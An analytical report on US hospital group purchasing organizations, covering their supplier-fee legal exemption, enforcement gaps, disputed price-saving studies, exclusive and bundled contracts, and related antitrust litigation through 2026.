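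By 2014 no supplier had filed a complaint. HGPII's representatives told GAO that suppliers might have nothing to complain about, but thought it more likely that too few of them knew the procedure existed. A representative of small device makers had never heard of it when GAO asked two years earlier. A supplier might also hesitate to accuse a GPO whose next contract it hopes to win. Suppliers were complaining elsewhere, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was receiving complaints about GPOs every year.

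The procedure was also open only to suppliers. A hospital that suspected its GPO of choosing a worse bid to earn a fee had no equivalent procedure.

### The disclosures that officials rarely requested

The department has had the power to see every GPO's fee statements since the exemption took effect. HHS OIG decided in its 1989 draft not to require routine submission because it thought limited disclosure was enough to serve the purpose of the law. The office seldom asked for the statements after that. Its officials told GAO in 2012 that they had little money for collecting information outside specific audits and investigations, and that the statements might not show whether a GPO had broken the law.

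The statements show what suppliers paid, which the law allows. To find out whether a fee had influenced a contract, an official would also need the losing bids and the GPO's scoring of them. GAO noted that because the exemption permits the fees, enforcing the law cannot settle whether the fees discourage GPOs from seeking the lowest price.

Between 2004 and 2012 the inspector general's office imposed no penalties on any GPO. It took part in two investigations of alleged violations of the anti-kickback law, both prompted by lawsuits that private citizens filed on the government's behalf. The Justice Department declined to join either suit. One of them, against Novation and others, was settled in 2010. Federal prosecutors in northern Texas also opened a criminal inquiry into a GPO in 2003, after a referral from the inspector general's office, and closed it in 2007.

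Competition authorities did little more. FTC staff told GAO that they lacked the data for a rigorous analysis of the industry, and the agency took no action against any GPO in the decade to 2014. The only lawsuit that GAO identified from these years accused a GPO of bargaining too hard. In 2007 the Justice Department alleged that an Arizona group had pushed the wages of temporary nurses below competitive levels by making its hospitals use only staffing agencies that accepted its rates. The group settled and agreed to stop.

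According to GAO's summary of guidelines that the two agencies issued in 1996, the agencies will generally not challenge a purchasing group if it accounts for less than 35 percent of a product's sales and the product costs less than 20 percent of each member's revenue. These limits reflect a similar concern, protecting suppliers from an overly powerful buyer and members' customers from collusion. A small GPO that favored its suppliers at its members' expense would meet both limits.

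### Where the fees went in 2012

The fullest public account of the money involved comes from a GAO questionnaire sent to the five largest groups of the time (Premier, Novation, MedAssets, HealthTrust and Amerinet). Their members bought $130.7 billion of goods and services through them in 2012. That figure is uncertain, because the same five groups reported $154.7 billion to a trade magazine for 2011, and a real drop that large in one year seems unlikely.

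Suppliers paid the five groups $2.3 billion in fees, or about 1.8 percent of the purchases. That is below the usual 3 percent partly because distributors, which deliver goods that others make, often pay less than 1 percent. The fees made up at least 83 percent of each group's revenue. Adjusted for inflation, total fees were 20 percent higher than in 2008, which the groups attributed to larger purchases and more products on contract. Two of the five could not supply figures for earlier years because they do not keep records that long.

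The highest fees were 9.9 and 11.12 percent. Both were for drugs that two of the GPOs sold under their own brand names, and included a charge for using the brand. The 9.9 percent fee varied with the supplier's sales, and the supplier had agreed to pay more because hospitals ordered the drug in advance. A company that supplied five generic drugs paid the 11.12 percent fee. No fee was above 3 percent at the three GPOs without their own brands.

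The groups passed on $1.6 billion, or 70 percent of the fees, compared with about half in the first 2005 audit and 42 percent in the second. The samples differ, but the increase fits the claim that GPOs compete for members. The group that reported passing on 100 percent returned its fees to its original owners, who then paid its running costs, so they kept less than the full amount. GAO's figures also combine payments to owners with payments to ordinary members, so a hospital without shares may have received much less than 70 percent.

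The five groups kept about $700 million, roughly 0.5 percent of what members spent. A defender could reasonably call that a low price for negotiating thousands of contracts, but critics worry less about what the groups keep than about the higher prices that suppliers may be able to charge.

Some group purchasing organizations (GPOs) already operate without supplier fees. In 2011, according to the Government Accountability Office, two members of the Healthcare Group Purchasing Industry Initiative relied on payments from their customers instead. A subsidiary of one large GPO charged hospitals $50,000 a year for a website where they could compare prices, negotiate with suppliers and track their contracts. In its first year it reported 600 hospitals with more than $10 billion in purchasing power. If every hospital paid the full price, the subsidiary would collect $30 million a year, or about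 0.3 percent of that purchasing power. But the hospitals did their own negotiating, and several GPOs objected that one example could not show that the whole industry would survive on subscriptions.

### New owners and the argument over repeal

There were more than 100 purchasing groups when Congress exempted the industry in 1986. The number has since grown to over 600, but the six largest handled almost 90 percent of the business in 2007, and mergers have continued. In 2007 HealthTrust took over purchasing for a smaller group, Consorta, which received a stake in HealthTrust in return. In 2010 MedAssets, then a listed company, bought Broadlane, the group that had turned down the cheaper surgical towel. MedAssets' purchasing volume rose from about $24 billion in 2009 to $45 billion in 2011, according to GAO.

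The owners of a GPO get the money it does not pass on. When hospitals own the group, that money goes to hospitals, although not always to the ones whose purchases produced it. Outside investors expect a share too. Hospitals owned Premier until 2013, when it sold shares to the public while its member hospitals kept a large stake. In late 2025 Patient Square Capital, a private equity firm, bought Premier for about $2.6 billion and took it off the stock market. Premier had to report its fee income every quarter while it was listed, and its new owner is likely to publish less.

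The exemption does not depend on who owns the GPO, unless the owner also wholly owns the members. Because physicians can influence what a hospital buys, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires GPOs to report any ownership stake a physician holds in them.

Proposals to repeal the exemption have come from doctors as well as from critics in the supply business. Medical students asked the American Medical Association to support repeal in 2016, and its board refused. In 2018 the association's section for hospital medical staff asked it to seek repeal for both GPOs and pharmacy benefit managers, the drug-plan middlemen who also rely on the exemption. The association's Council on Medical Service agreed that the exemption was flawed but advised against repeal and called for more public transparency instead. It argued that there was little evidence of the exemption's effects, that GPOs might collect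 the same money under other names, and that the disruption could hurt small practices as well as hospitals.

The council had a stake in the question, because the association's members get discounts through a distributor that works with a GPO. It relied partly on two economic models by Hu and colleagues, but neither combines rival bidders with a GPO that pursues its own profit. Its concern about renamed fees is more persuasive, but that is a reason to write a repeal that also covers other payments from suppliers.

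GAO heard similar warnings in 2014. Most of the people it interviewed expected repeal to cause some disruption at first, and some thought small hospitals would struggle and might merge into larger systems. GAO thought this risk might shrink as hospitals consolidated, because large systems can more easily pay a GPO directly or negotiate for themselves. It did not recommend repeal. In August 2026 the eCFR still contained the exemption, with the 3 percent threshold and the yearly statement.

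## Whether hospitals pay less through purchasing groups

Disputes about GPO prices often mix up two questions. One is whether hospitals pay less than they would if purchasing groups did not exist. The other is whether they pay more than they would if members, not suppliers, funded the groups. The answer to both could be yes. Suppose that, after all fees and share-backs, an infusion pump costs $1,000 through a supplier-funded GPO but would cost $1,150 if GPOs did not exist and $980 if members funded the GPO. The GPO then saves hospitals 13 percent, but they pay about 2 percent more than they would if members funded it.

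Researchers can't easily observe either alternative, because nearly every American hospital uses a GPO and supplier fees fund nearly every large GPO. The two main studies of actual prices instead compare the contract price with what members pay when they buy outside the contract. That outside price isn't what a hospital would pay without GPOs, since a hospital can show the contract price to a rival supplier and ask for a lower one.

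### GAO's pilot study in one city

In 2002, at the request of a Senate subcommittee, GAO collected the prices that 18 hospitals in one metropolitan area had paid for pacemakers and for safety needles, which have features that protect staff from needlestick injuries. Most of the purchases were made in 2000. The hospitals had bought 121 models of pacemaker and 196 models of safety needle, but GAO could compare prices only for models that at least one hospital had bought through a GPO and another had negotiated for alone. That left 41 pacemaker models and six needle models.

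For all six needles, the median GPO price was 1 to 5 percent higher than the median price hospitals negotiated themselves. The difference varied far more for pacemakers, with GPO prices ranging from 26 percent lower to 39 percent higher.

| Pacemaker buyers | Models compared | Cheaper through a GPO | Dearer through a GPO | Same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 41 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Medium-sized (200–499 beds) | 25 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
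| Large (500 beds or more) | 11 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The four small hospitals always did better with a GPO contract, though only by 1 to 6 percent, while the three large ones rarely did. This is what one would expect if a GPO mainly helps buyers that have little bargaining power of their own.

Larger GPOs did not reliably get better prices. Members of the largest GPOs paid less than members of smaller ones for 18 of 19 types of needle, but for only 5 of 18 pacemakers. Hospital staff told GAO that they chose needles mainly on cost and pacemakers mainly on clinical considerations. Even a large GPO may therefore have trouble promising a pacemaker manufacturer more business.

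The prices leave out manufacturers' rebates and any fees that GPOs passed back to hospitals. GPOs passed back about half of their fees in those years, so a 3 percent fee might return 1.5 percent of the price to the hospital. That would cancel the smallest gaps on needles, but not a 39 percent gap on a pacemaker. The needle result also depends on very few buyers, since only 15 percent of the 18 hospitals, or fewer than three, had bought a needle outside their GPO contracts. A hospital is also most likely to negotiate for itself where it expects to beat the GPO, which biases the comparison against GPOs. Purchasing-group executives objected that GAO had looked at only two products, according to AuntMinnie's *Article claims GPOs don't cut costs*.

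GAO called the study exploratory and planned a broader one with more cities, devices, hospitals and GPOs. Its next report on the industry, in 2003, examined GPO business practices instead, and GAO's 2014 list of its GPO reports includes no second price study. FTC staff told GAO in 2014 that, besides the shortage of data, there were significant methodological problems in analyzing the industry.

### Asking suppliers to bid again

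A hospital can test its GPO's price by inviting new bids for the same purchase. *An Empirical Analysis of Aftermarket Transactions by Hospitals* (Litan, Singer and Birkenbach, 2012) uses the records of MEMdata, a broker that runs such auctions for hospital equipment. The hospital sends MEMdata the offer it has received under its GPO contract. Suppliers outside the contract then bid, the contract supplier may lower its price, and the hospital chooses. MEMdata charges a percentage of what the hospital saves.

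The records cover 8,110 auctions for 341 hospitals between 2001 and 2010. The average price fell about 9 percent, from $81,436 to $73,990. The price fell in 77 percent of the auctions, stayed the same in 22 percent and rose in just over 1 percent. Litan and colleagues averaged the percentage saving in each auction and reported 10 percent. Their other figure, 14 percent, counts only the auctions in which the price fell, so 10 percent is the better estimate of what a hospital could expect to save.

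Competition increased savings. The first rival bid added about 1.7 percentage points and the second about 1.5. Savings were 4 points larger when there was only one contract supplier's price to beat.

Litan and colleagues argued that GPOs would probably seek more competitive bids if the law stopped suppliers from paying them. Their data can't test this, because the hospital both used a middleman that was paid differently and held a second round of bidding. MEMdata ran all the auctions, so the data include no comparison with a broker that earned a percentage of the purchase price. If such a broker had also cut prices by 10 percent, the way GPOs are paid would explain none of the saving.

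A second round of bidding saves money even when the GPO has bargained well. Suppose the best new bid is equally likely to be 10 percent above the GPO's price or 10 percent below it. The hospital accepts the low bids and ignores the high ones, so it saves 5 percent on average, even though the average of these bids equals the GPO's price.

Hospitals may also have chosen to re-bid the purchases that looked overpriced. Litan and colleagues thought this unlikely, because hospitals had no benchmark to judge by and more than a fifth of the auctions saved nothing. That argument is weak, because the sample would be skewed even if hospitals were only slightly better than chance at guessing which purchases were overpriced. A stronger argument is that MEMdata's terms invited hospitals to forward all their equipment proposals, and a hospital that did so would not have been selecting among them. The study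 does not report how many did. It does show that the hospitals were close to the national average in beds and revenue, but they could still have re-bid purchases that were not typical.

### The missing prices and missing costs

About 40 percent of the records had no winning price, so Litan and colleagues used the lowest bid from a supplier outside the GPO contract, which assumes that the hospital took that bid. Some hospitals may have stayed with the contract supplier or paid more for a better machine. If hospitals had paid the GPO's price in all of these cases, and the savings estimated for them were about as large as the rest, the average saving would drop from 10 to 6 percent. The article also reports the range of winning prices inconsistently, as $29.95 to $2.8 million in the text and $0 to $5.29 million in the summary table.

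The calculation also compares only the two prices, without subtracting MEMdata's fee, the share-back a hospital loses by buying outside the contract, or any penalty for doing so. With a 3 percent supplier fee and a 70 percent share-back, the lost share-back would reduce the saving by 2.1 percentage points. Some other omissions understate the saving. Many hospitals had already negotiated further before they came to MEMdata, and a supplier that kept its price but added free installation is counted as saving the hospital nothing.

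Litan and colleagues found no significant difference between savings in 2001 and 2010 after removing extreme values and adjusting for the hospital, the type of equipment and the number of bids. The average saving of 15 percent in 2010 therefore does not show that GPO contracts were getting worse.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group that had long opposed GPOs, funded an earlier version of the journal article in 2010. The researchers told GAO that a grant to the association had paid for the data. According to Health Populi, a health care blog, that version estimated savings of up to 18 percent for 2010 and claimed that ending the legal exemption for supplier fees would cut private health spending by up to $25 billion a year. The journal article contains no such national estimate.

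Even with these problems, the price cuts are hard to dismiss altogether. Hospitals could often get a better price on equipment than their GPO contract offered, but the study does not show that supplier fees were the reason.

### The trade association's reply

*GPOS and the Health Care Supply Chain* (Johnston and Rooney, 2013) responded to the study in the same journal. Curtis Rooney was president of HSCA, the GPO trade association, and Carl Johnston was an economist at Chapman University. They asked for the data, but Litan and colleagues could not share it because of a confidentiality agreement with MEMdata. Johnston and Rooney could have bought the data from MEMdata but said they lacked the resources, so they criticized the study's method without being able to check its numbers.

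Their best point is that a hospital re-bidding a scanner is about to buy one, so the winning supplier is certain of a sale. A GPO usually asks for prices before anyone knows how many scanners its members will order. A supplier therefore has good reason to offer the hospital a lower price, and an even lower one if it is trying to win its first business there. Re-bidding would then produce savings however the GPO was paid.

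But it also raises the question of why more GPOs don't gather firm orders before they negotiate. Johnston and Rooney note that some combine several hospitals' planned purchases into a "bulk buy." Comparing those prices with MEMdata's would be fairer, because both would involve committed buyers.

They also pointed out that equipment makes up only about 20 percent of the GPO market. Litan and colleagues had acknowledged this limit, saying they did not know whether the result would hold for drugs or everyday supplies. An auction may save enough on a $1 million scanner to be worth holding, but not on a box of syringes.

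Johnston and Rooney also objected that price reductions in the 2010 version appeared significant in only five of twenty product categories. This objection fails because the category figures in the published article test whether savings differed from those on equipment with no category. Imaging equipment shows no significant difference, which means that its savings were similar, not that it had none.

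### What hospitals say they save

The evidence that GPOs save hospitals money comes mostly from hospitals' own reports. In 2010 GAO searched 11 databases for research published since 2004 on how GPOs affect prices and found one peer-reviewed article. Lawton Burns and Andrew Lee had surveyed hospital purchasing managers, of whom 16 percent responded. Those who did believed that GPOs lowered prices and the cost of negotiating. Burns and Lee found little sign that the low response rate had biased the results, but they acknowledged that they had measured perceptions rather than actual savings.

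In this review, GAO described the other articles it found as mainly anecdotal, with no empirical analyses, and it did not assess the methods of any of them. Yet the trade association's *GAO Report on GPOs Details Cost Savings* (HSCA, 2010) said that all the literature GAO reviewed had confirmed that GPOs lower product prices. Later that year, Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, released another GAO review and said that no data existed to verify the effect independently in either direction (Senate Finance Committee, *Grassley*, 2010).

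The American Hospital Association funded a 2014 survey by Burns and Briggs. In a summary for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they concluded that the results resolved the old concerns. They reported that hospitals do not think supplier fees influence their buying decisions and see the fees as a source of savings, because most of the money comes back to them.

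That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Critics worry that fees affect which suppliers the GPO chooses, and a purchasing manager who never sees the losing bids cannot tell whether they do. The managers can better judge whether the GPO saves them work, so their answers are useful evidence on that.

Estimates of national savings depend on similar reports from hospitals. Eugene Schneller's 2009 study, which the trade association funded under its former name, estimated that hospitals saved up to $36 billion a year. GAO noted that the study did not give its survey's response rate or explain how it chose the hospitals, and that small hospitals were underrepresented. Hospitals also calculated their savings in different ways. The association funded another study that year, in which Goldenberg and King used hospitals' reports of saving 10 to 18 percent to estimate national savings of up to $64 billion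 for 2008.

The size of the market makes these totals doubtful. The six largest GPOs, which handled almost 90 percent of hospitals' GPO purchases, reported a combined volume of $108.7 billion to GAO for 2008. That implies about $120 billion for all GPOs. If GPOs had cut prices by 18 percent, the same goods would have cost about $146 billion without them, a saving of $26 billion. Schneller's $36 billion would require a price cut of 23 percent. Goldenberg and King's total may include nursing homes and other buyers, but it is still hard to reconcile with what the GPOs reported.

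The critics' $25 billion figure has the same problem. Even if a 10 percent saving applied to every product and supplier fees were the only cause, it would come to $12 billion on a $120 billion market. Litan and colleagues put the value of GPO contracts in 2009 at $200 billion to $300 billion, citing figures that came partly from GPO-funded studies. A larger market estimate helped both sides by making either the savings or the waste look bigger.

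### The 2017 analysis

Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, wrote a defense of GPOs in 2017 with Dan O'Brien, a former deputy director of the FTC's economics bureau, and the lawyer Russell Anello. HSCA issued it (Becker's Hospital Review, *GPOs lower costs and boost competition, HSCA report finds*). Their summary, *Five things to know about the role of GPOs in the healthcare* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2017), puts the saving from using a GPO at 10 to 18 percent.

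Hospitals had reported the same range to Goldenberg and King eight years earlier. Rooney's *How GPOs cut costs healthcare system and Medicare* also quoted it, from a report by the consulting firm Dobson DaVanzo. The summary offers no new price data, so the repeated figure should not count as several independent findings.

The analysis is more convincing when it argues that GPOs reduce paperwork. If 1,000 suppliers each negotiated with 2,000 hospitals, there would be 2 million negotiations, compared with 1,000 if each supplier negotiated once with a GPO. The reduction would still be large after accounting for the fact that hospitals do not buy from every supplier and many still negotiate separately. It would be the same if member hospitals, rather than suppliers, paid the GPO.

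The analysis applied what RevCycleIntelligence calls the neutrality principle to the question of who should pay the GPO's fee. Under this principle, a charge on a sale has the same effect whether the buyer or the seller pays it. If members paid the fee instead of suppliers, suppliers would lower their prices by the same amount, and members would spend the same in total.

The neutrality argument works for a charge that nobody in the sale can change, such as a sales tax, but a supplier can raise a GPO's fee to win a contract, as the glove supplier did. Neutrality also undercuts the claim that member fees would raise hospitals' costs. If neutrality held exactly, the only added cost would be collecting the money from hospitals, and the summary gives no figure for that.

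### The value of knowing what others pay

According to Penn LDI, research by the Wharton economists Matthew Grennan and Ashley Swanson found that hospitals benefit from seeing what other hospitals pay. Burns and Briggs's survey suggested the same. When a hospital uses its GPO's data to negotiate a purchase outside the contract, the low price will count against the GPO in a study like GAO's, even though the GPO helped the hospital get it.

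A hospital could pay for the information by subscription, so the benefit does not depend on supplier fees. It also does not depend on the GPO negotiating well.

Alok Kumar and colleagues later found that a supplier performs better for a hospital when the GPO monitors it (American Marketing Association, *A Triadic Dance When B2B Buying Groups Shape Buyer Supplier Relationships*, 2023). The benefit varies with how much the hospital depends on the supplier and how well it can manage the supplier itself (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, *Study suggests purchasing organizations could reduce health care costs*). Better performance may be worth paying for, and a comparison of prices alone would miss it. However, the finding does not show whether the GPO obtained the lowest price available.

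### Data that would answer the two questions

Researchers could estimate much of what group purchasing saves by studying invoices from hospitals that join a GPO or whose GPO adds a new product to its contracts. They could compare how the price of an item changes at these hospitals with how it changes at hospitals whose membership and contracts stay the same. They would also need to count rebates, share-backs and staff time. This would measure what one hospital gains by joining when most others already belong, but not what prices would be without any GPOs, because GPOs may also affect what suppliers charge outside their contracts.

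Isolating the effect of supplier fees requires different evidence, and no published study has done it. In 2014 GAO searched 28 databases and found only one study with empirical data on the question, by Litan and colleagues. The losing bids and the GPOs' scoring of them would be more informative, because an auditor could count how often a GPO passed over a cheaper product of equal quality whose supplier would have paid it a smaller fee. Only a consistent pattern of such choices would suggest that the fees influenced them.

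A GPO could also run an experiment. For a random half of the contracts due for renewal, it would ask for bids with no supplier fee and charge members a fixed sum instead. It would then compare the change in members' total cost between the two halves. Suppose these changes typically vary by about 10 percent for unrelated reasons, and the fee raises costs by 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of contracts needed in each half is roughly

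2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10/2)² ≈ 392.

A GPO that renews about 800 contracts over three years could do this in one contract cycle. If the fee effect were half as large, it would take four times as many contracts.

Outside researchers would have trouble getting any of these records. MEMdata barred Litan and colleagues from disclosing prices for any supplier, GPO, hospital or equipment model. Device makers also put confidentiality clauses in their contracts with hospitals. Johnston and Rooney, citing a 2012 GAO report on implantable devices, wrote that some hospitals pay thousands of dollars more than others for products such as defibrillators and hip replacements. They asked Congress to ban the clauses. A ban would make it easier to compare what hospitals pay, but the bids that GPOs turned down would remain private.

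## Exclusive contracts: bargaining power and excluded suppliers

Hospitals can get lower prices by giving up some of their choice of suppliers. A supplier that will get all of a group's business has reason to bid lower than one that might get half of it. But an exclusive contract also shuts out other suppliers, including any with a better product, and a supplier may be willing to pay the group's purchasing agent to keep competitors out.

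### Why a promise to buy from one supplier lowers the price

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each make gloves for $6 a box, and ten hospitals need 100,000 boxes each. Five hospitals prefer A's gloves and would pay $2 a box more for them than for B's. The other five prefer B's by the same amount. If each hospital negotiates alone, A can charge the hospitals that prefer its gloves $8 a box, because B would lose money below $6. B can charge the other five $8 for the same reason, so the ten hospitals spend $8 million in total.

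Now the hospitals promise to buy all their gloves from whichever company makes the group the better offer. For the group as a whole, the two products are equally good, so either company can win the order for a million boxes by bidding a cent less than the other. The price falls to about $6 a box, and the total to about $6 million. If A wins, the hospitals that preferred A save $2 a box. The others get gloves that are worth $2 less to them but also cost $2 less, so they are no worse off.

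Dana (2012), in *Buyer groups as strategic commitments*, showed that even small groups can increase competition between sellers if their members have different preferences and commit to buying from one seller. In the example, two hospitals with opposite preferences would also get the $6 price. If all ten had preferred A by $2, the group would have paid $8, the same price its members would have paid alone.

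A group's commitment to exclude the losing seller matters more than its size. If hospitals that prefer B can still buy from B after A wins, B can let A have the contract and keep charging them $8. Jeon and Menicucci (2018), in *On the Unprofitability of Buyer Groups When Sellers Compete*, found that buyers gain nothing from forming a group that cannot commit to excluding a seller. They can even lose if each extra unit costs sellers more to make than the last, assuming the sellers settle on the outcome that suits them best. A seller can lure away one separate buyer with a small increase in output, but it needs a much larger increase to win a whole group, so it competes less hard.

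Drug prices fit this account. Jeon and Menicucci cite research by Ellison and Snyder on off-patent antibiotics with generic competitors. Large drugstore chains paid about the same as independent drugstores, while hospitals and health maintenance organizations got substantial discounts. Hospitals can limit their doctors to a list of approved drugs, but drugstores have little control over what doctors prescribe.

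Suppliers don't necessarily want exclusivity. O'Brien and Shaffer (1997), in *Nonlinear Supply Contracts, Exclusive Dealing, and Equilibrium Market Foreclosure*, modeled two manufacturers that sell through a single retailer. Both manufacturers did worse when the retailer carried only one of them, because a manufacturer has to pay a lot to keep its rival out. According to Chen and Li (2013), in *Group Buying Commitment and Sellers’ Competitive Advantages*, exclusivity helps buyers when the products are of similar quality but can hurt them when one is clearly better.

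### How an agent can sell the promise

In the glove example, competition between A and B saves the members $2 million. The agent could instead keep the price at $8 and let the companies bid for exclusivity by offering it payments. Before making its payment, the winner would earn $2 million more than its costs, so each company would offer nearly that much. The companies would compete as hard as before, but the money would go to the agent instead of the members.

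Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Exclusion of Competition for Hospital Sales Through Group Purchasing Organizations* (2002) that something like this was happening in hospital purchasing. He listed payments that did not depend on how much hospitals bought, including shares in suppliers and fees for considering a product. Ten to fifteen companies had reportedly agreed to pay $1 million a year each to fund a Premier institute that evaluated new technology. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group opposed to GPOs, funded the early part of Elhauge's work.

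A dominant supplier can also buy exclusivity from the hospitals themselves, and Elhauge explained why they might accept a bad deal. Suppose a new glove maker would save each of the ten hospitals $100,000 a year but needs at least five of them as customers to survive. The existing supplier offers each hospital $20,000 to sign an exclusive contract. A hospital that expects six others to sign takes the money because the new company will fail anyway. If all ten reason this way, together they receive $200,000 and give up savings of $1 million a year. An agent bargaining for all ten would reject the offer unless the supplier paid the agent to accept it.

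### The terms that keep members from leaving

A sole-source contract puts only one supplier of a product on the GPO's list, but it does not by itself stop a hospital from buying elsewhere. One of the five large GPOs that answered GAO's questionnaire said about 18 percent of its members' spending went through such contracts. All five said most of their contracts had at least two suppliers.

Sole-source contracts are more restrictive if the GPO also limits outside buying. Under a 1996 policy that Elhauge quotes, Premier's members had to sign a letter promising to comply with its committed contracts. A compliance committee could recommend financial penalties or expulsion for a hospital that refused. Premier's lawyer replied that members could buy from other suppliers once they had met the committed percentage.

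With a purchase-share commitment, a hospital gets a discount only if it buys a certain percentage of its needs from one supplier. Suppose supplier A's list price for gloves is $10 a box, and a hospital that buys at least 80 percent of its gloves from A gets a rebate of $2 a box. A hospital that buys all 100,000 boxes from A pays $800,000. If it moves 30,000 boxes to a new supplier, it loses the rebate and pays A $700,000 for the other 70,000. For the move to save money, the new supplier would have to charge less than $3.33 a box, well below the $6 it costs to make one. A rival that could supply all 100,000 boxes would only have to beat $8. The commitment therefore does most to keep out small or new companies.

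Bundles extend the penalty to other products. Suppose a hospital spends $100,000 on each of 12 products and gets 5 percent back if it meets its commitment on all of them. If it buys one of them elsewhere, it loses the whole $60,000 rebate, so a rival that makes only that product has to offer it for less than $40,000. One Novation program covered 12 product categories from five manufacturers and required hospitals to buy 95 percent of their needs in those categories from those manufacturers. It also barred them from "competitive product evaluations" in those categories, so they could not easily find out whether a rival's product was better.

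Long contract terms delay the next round of bidding. Elhauge cites a report that Premier had a seven-and-a-half-year contract requiring hospitals to buy 90 percent of their syringes from Becton Dickinson. By 2012, according to GAO, most contracts at the five large GPOs ran for three years. The GPOs still used longer contracts for products such as intravenous systems, where hospitals have to retrain staff if they switch.

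Having to repay past rebates can make leaving a contract almost impossible. Under the Novation program, a hospital that did not comply for the full five years could have to return every incentive payment it had received. If the glove contract had the same rule, a hospital that left after four years would have to repay $800,000 in rebates. Staying for the fifth year would also cost $800,000, so a rival would have to give its gloves away just to match the existing contract. The penalty would end when the contract expired a year later.

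Vizient, now the largest GPO, has a milder version. It groups disposable supplies into 13 bundles. A member must meet 90 percent of its commitment on a product to get that product's rebate, and 75 percent across the bundle to get any rebate. These terms come from a court opinion in a medical-tape supplier's lawsuit against Vizient.

### Do these contracts exclude better products?

Elhauge was mainly concerned about products that companies never develop. Suppose a new device costs $100 million to develop, has a 50 percent chance of working and would earn $300,000 from each of 1,000 hospitals. The expected revenue is $150 million, so investors fund it. If exclusive contracts close off 71 percent of the hospitals, expected revenue falls to $43.5 million and nobody invests. Closing off just over a third of the hospitals would be enough to stop the project.

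Exclusion can also keep existing products expensive. Masimo, which makes blood-oxygen sensors, told Elhauge that it charged over 30 percent less than the dominant supplier, Tyco's Nellcor brand. It sold 1 million sensors a year but needed to sell 7 million to reach its lowest unit cost. Retractable Technologies, the small Texas syringe maker that Premier now has under contract, also blamed its high prices on low volume. It said Novation had offered to carry its safety syringe only under Novation's own brand, at a price 270 percent higher than Retractable wanted to charge. Both companies had a financial interest in these claims.

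Elhauge estimated, on weak evidence, that exclusive contracts cost hospitals $1.6 billion to $6 billion a year. For the higher figure, he assumed that hospitals overpaid by 30 percent on everything they bought under committed programs, as Masimo said they did on sensors. The lower figure is based on a study of how competition affects airfares.

Bloch, Perlman and Brown, lawyers who had represented Novation and its parent VHA against Retractable, defended the contracts in their 2003 paper *An Analysis of Group Purchasing Organizations' Contracting Practices Under the Antitrust Laws*. They argued that a sole-source contract is not exclusive because hospitals can still buy elsewhere. They also noted that suppliers compete for the contract when it comes up for bidding, and that many contracts let the GPO leave on 60 to 90 days' notice. In their view, purchase-share discounts are fairer to small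 hospitals than volume discounts, because a hospital that needs 500,000 bandages a year cannot qualify for a discount on 800,000 but can buy 80 percent of its bandages from one supplier.

They also argued that a voluntary GPO needs commitments, because a supplier has less reason to offer it a low price if members only use that price to negotiate a better one elsewhere.

This is a good argument for commitments, but it weakens the claim that hospitals are free to leave. Suppliers give discounts for commitments because commitments make leaving costly. A better defense is that members gain from being tied to a supplier if several suppliers competed for the contract and the members received the discount. That defense is much weaker for a seven-year contract that makes hospitals repay past rebates if they break it, because a better product might appear in the second year.

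The two sides also disagreed about how much of the market the contracts closed off. Bloch and colleagues said courts were requiring plaintiffs to show exclusion from at least 40 percent of the market. By their figures, Novation and Premier together handled about 27 percent of hospital purchases of supplies and equipment. Elhauge put the two GPOs' combined share of purchases for hospital admissions and surgery at 53 percent or more. Whether their share reaches 40 percent therefore depends on how the market is defined.

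Neither figure is conclusive for a particular product, because suppliers differ in whether they can sell outside hospitals. Bandage makers can also sell to clinics and schools, for example, while pacemaker makers can't. Some purchases through a GPO also involve no commitment. In 1999, Novation's committed programs covered $5 billion of the $13.1 billion that its members bought through it. But a supplier with exclusive contracts at several GPOs can shut out rivals even if no single GPO is very large.

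### What the courts decided

Suppliers have had more success suing dominant manufacturers than suing GPOs. Kinetic Concepts, which made specialty hospital beds, sued Hill-Rom, which had about 90 percent of the market for standard beds. Kinetic Concepts alleged that Hill-Rom gave hospitals discounts on standard beds only if they also leased its specialty beds. A jury awarded Kinetic Concepts $520 million, after the tripling that antitrust law requires, and the companies settled for $250 million. Bloch and colleagues questioned the verdict because Kinetic Concepts had two large GPO contracts at the time of the trial.

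Retractable Technologies sued Becton Dickinson, Tyco, Novation and Premier in 2001. The defendants settled before trial, Becton Dickinson for $100 million in 2004, so no court decided whether the GPO contracts were illegal. In a second suit, against Becton Dickinson alone, a jury in 2013 rejected the claims about its contracts but found that it had tried to monopolize the safety-syringe market by other means. An appeals court overturned that finding in 2016.

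In 2005 a jury found that Tyco had broken antitrust law and awarded Masimo $140 million in damages before tripling. The judge upheld the finding on sole-source contracts and purchase-share discounts but threw out the damages and the finding on bundles. After a second trial on damages, Masimo won $43.5 million after tripling, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2009. The next year, the same court ruled against a group of hospitals that had sued Tyco over similar terms. It reasoned that the hospitals had a realistic alternative because they could give up the discount at any time and buy cheaper generic sensors.

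The most recent GPO case ended without a decision on exclusivity. Endure Industries, which sells medical supplies, bid for a medical-tape contract with Vizient and lost to 3M. It sued Vizient in 2020, alleging exclusive dealing and bid-rigging, among other things. The federal appeals court's opinion, *Endure Industries, Incorporated versus Vizient Incorporated* (Judge Smith, 2026), upheld a ruling against Endure because the company had not properly defined the market that Vizient supposedly monopolized.

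Endure had counted only supplies that acute-care hospitals bought through GPOs, or only those that Vizient's members bought. But of 629 hospitals that had left Vizient, 174 had stopped using GPOs altogether, and hospitals made about 28 percent of all their purchases outside GPOs. The court concluded that hospitals had other ways to buy. These figures are weak evidence about tape, because a hospital might buy its scanners directly and all its tape through a GPO. But Endure had the burden of proof and had not shown that switching GPOs was costly. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, as Law360's *High Court Won't Review Medical Tape Antitrust Case* reported.

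Manufacturers still risk antitrust liability over their contracts. According to Law360's *Medtronic Denied Bid To Nix $382M Antitrust Loss*, a jury found that Medtronic's contracts had blocked competition for a surgical device, and a California court let the verdict of about $382 million stand.

### Shortages of cheap injectable drugs

Critics also blame GPO contracts for shortages of generic injectable drugs, such as older chemotherapy drugs and antibiotics. They argue that a GPO drives the price close to cost and gives most of the business to one or two manufacturers. The losing bidders stop making the drug, and the winners earn too little to maintain their factories or keep spare capacity. When one factory fails an inspection, nobody can replace its output quickly.

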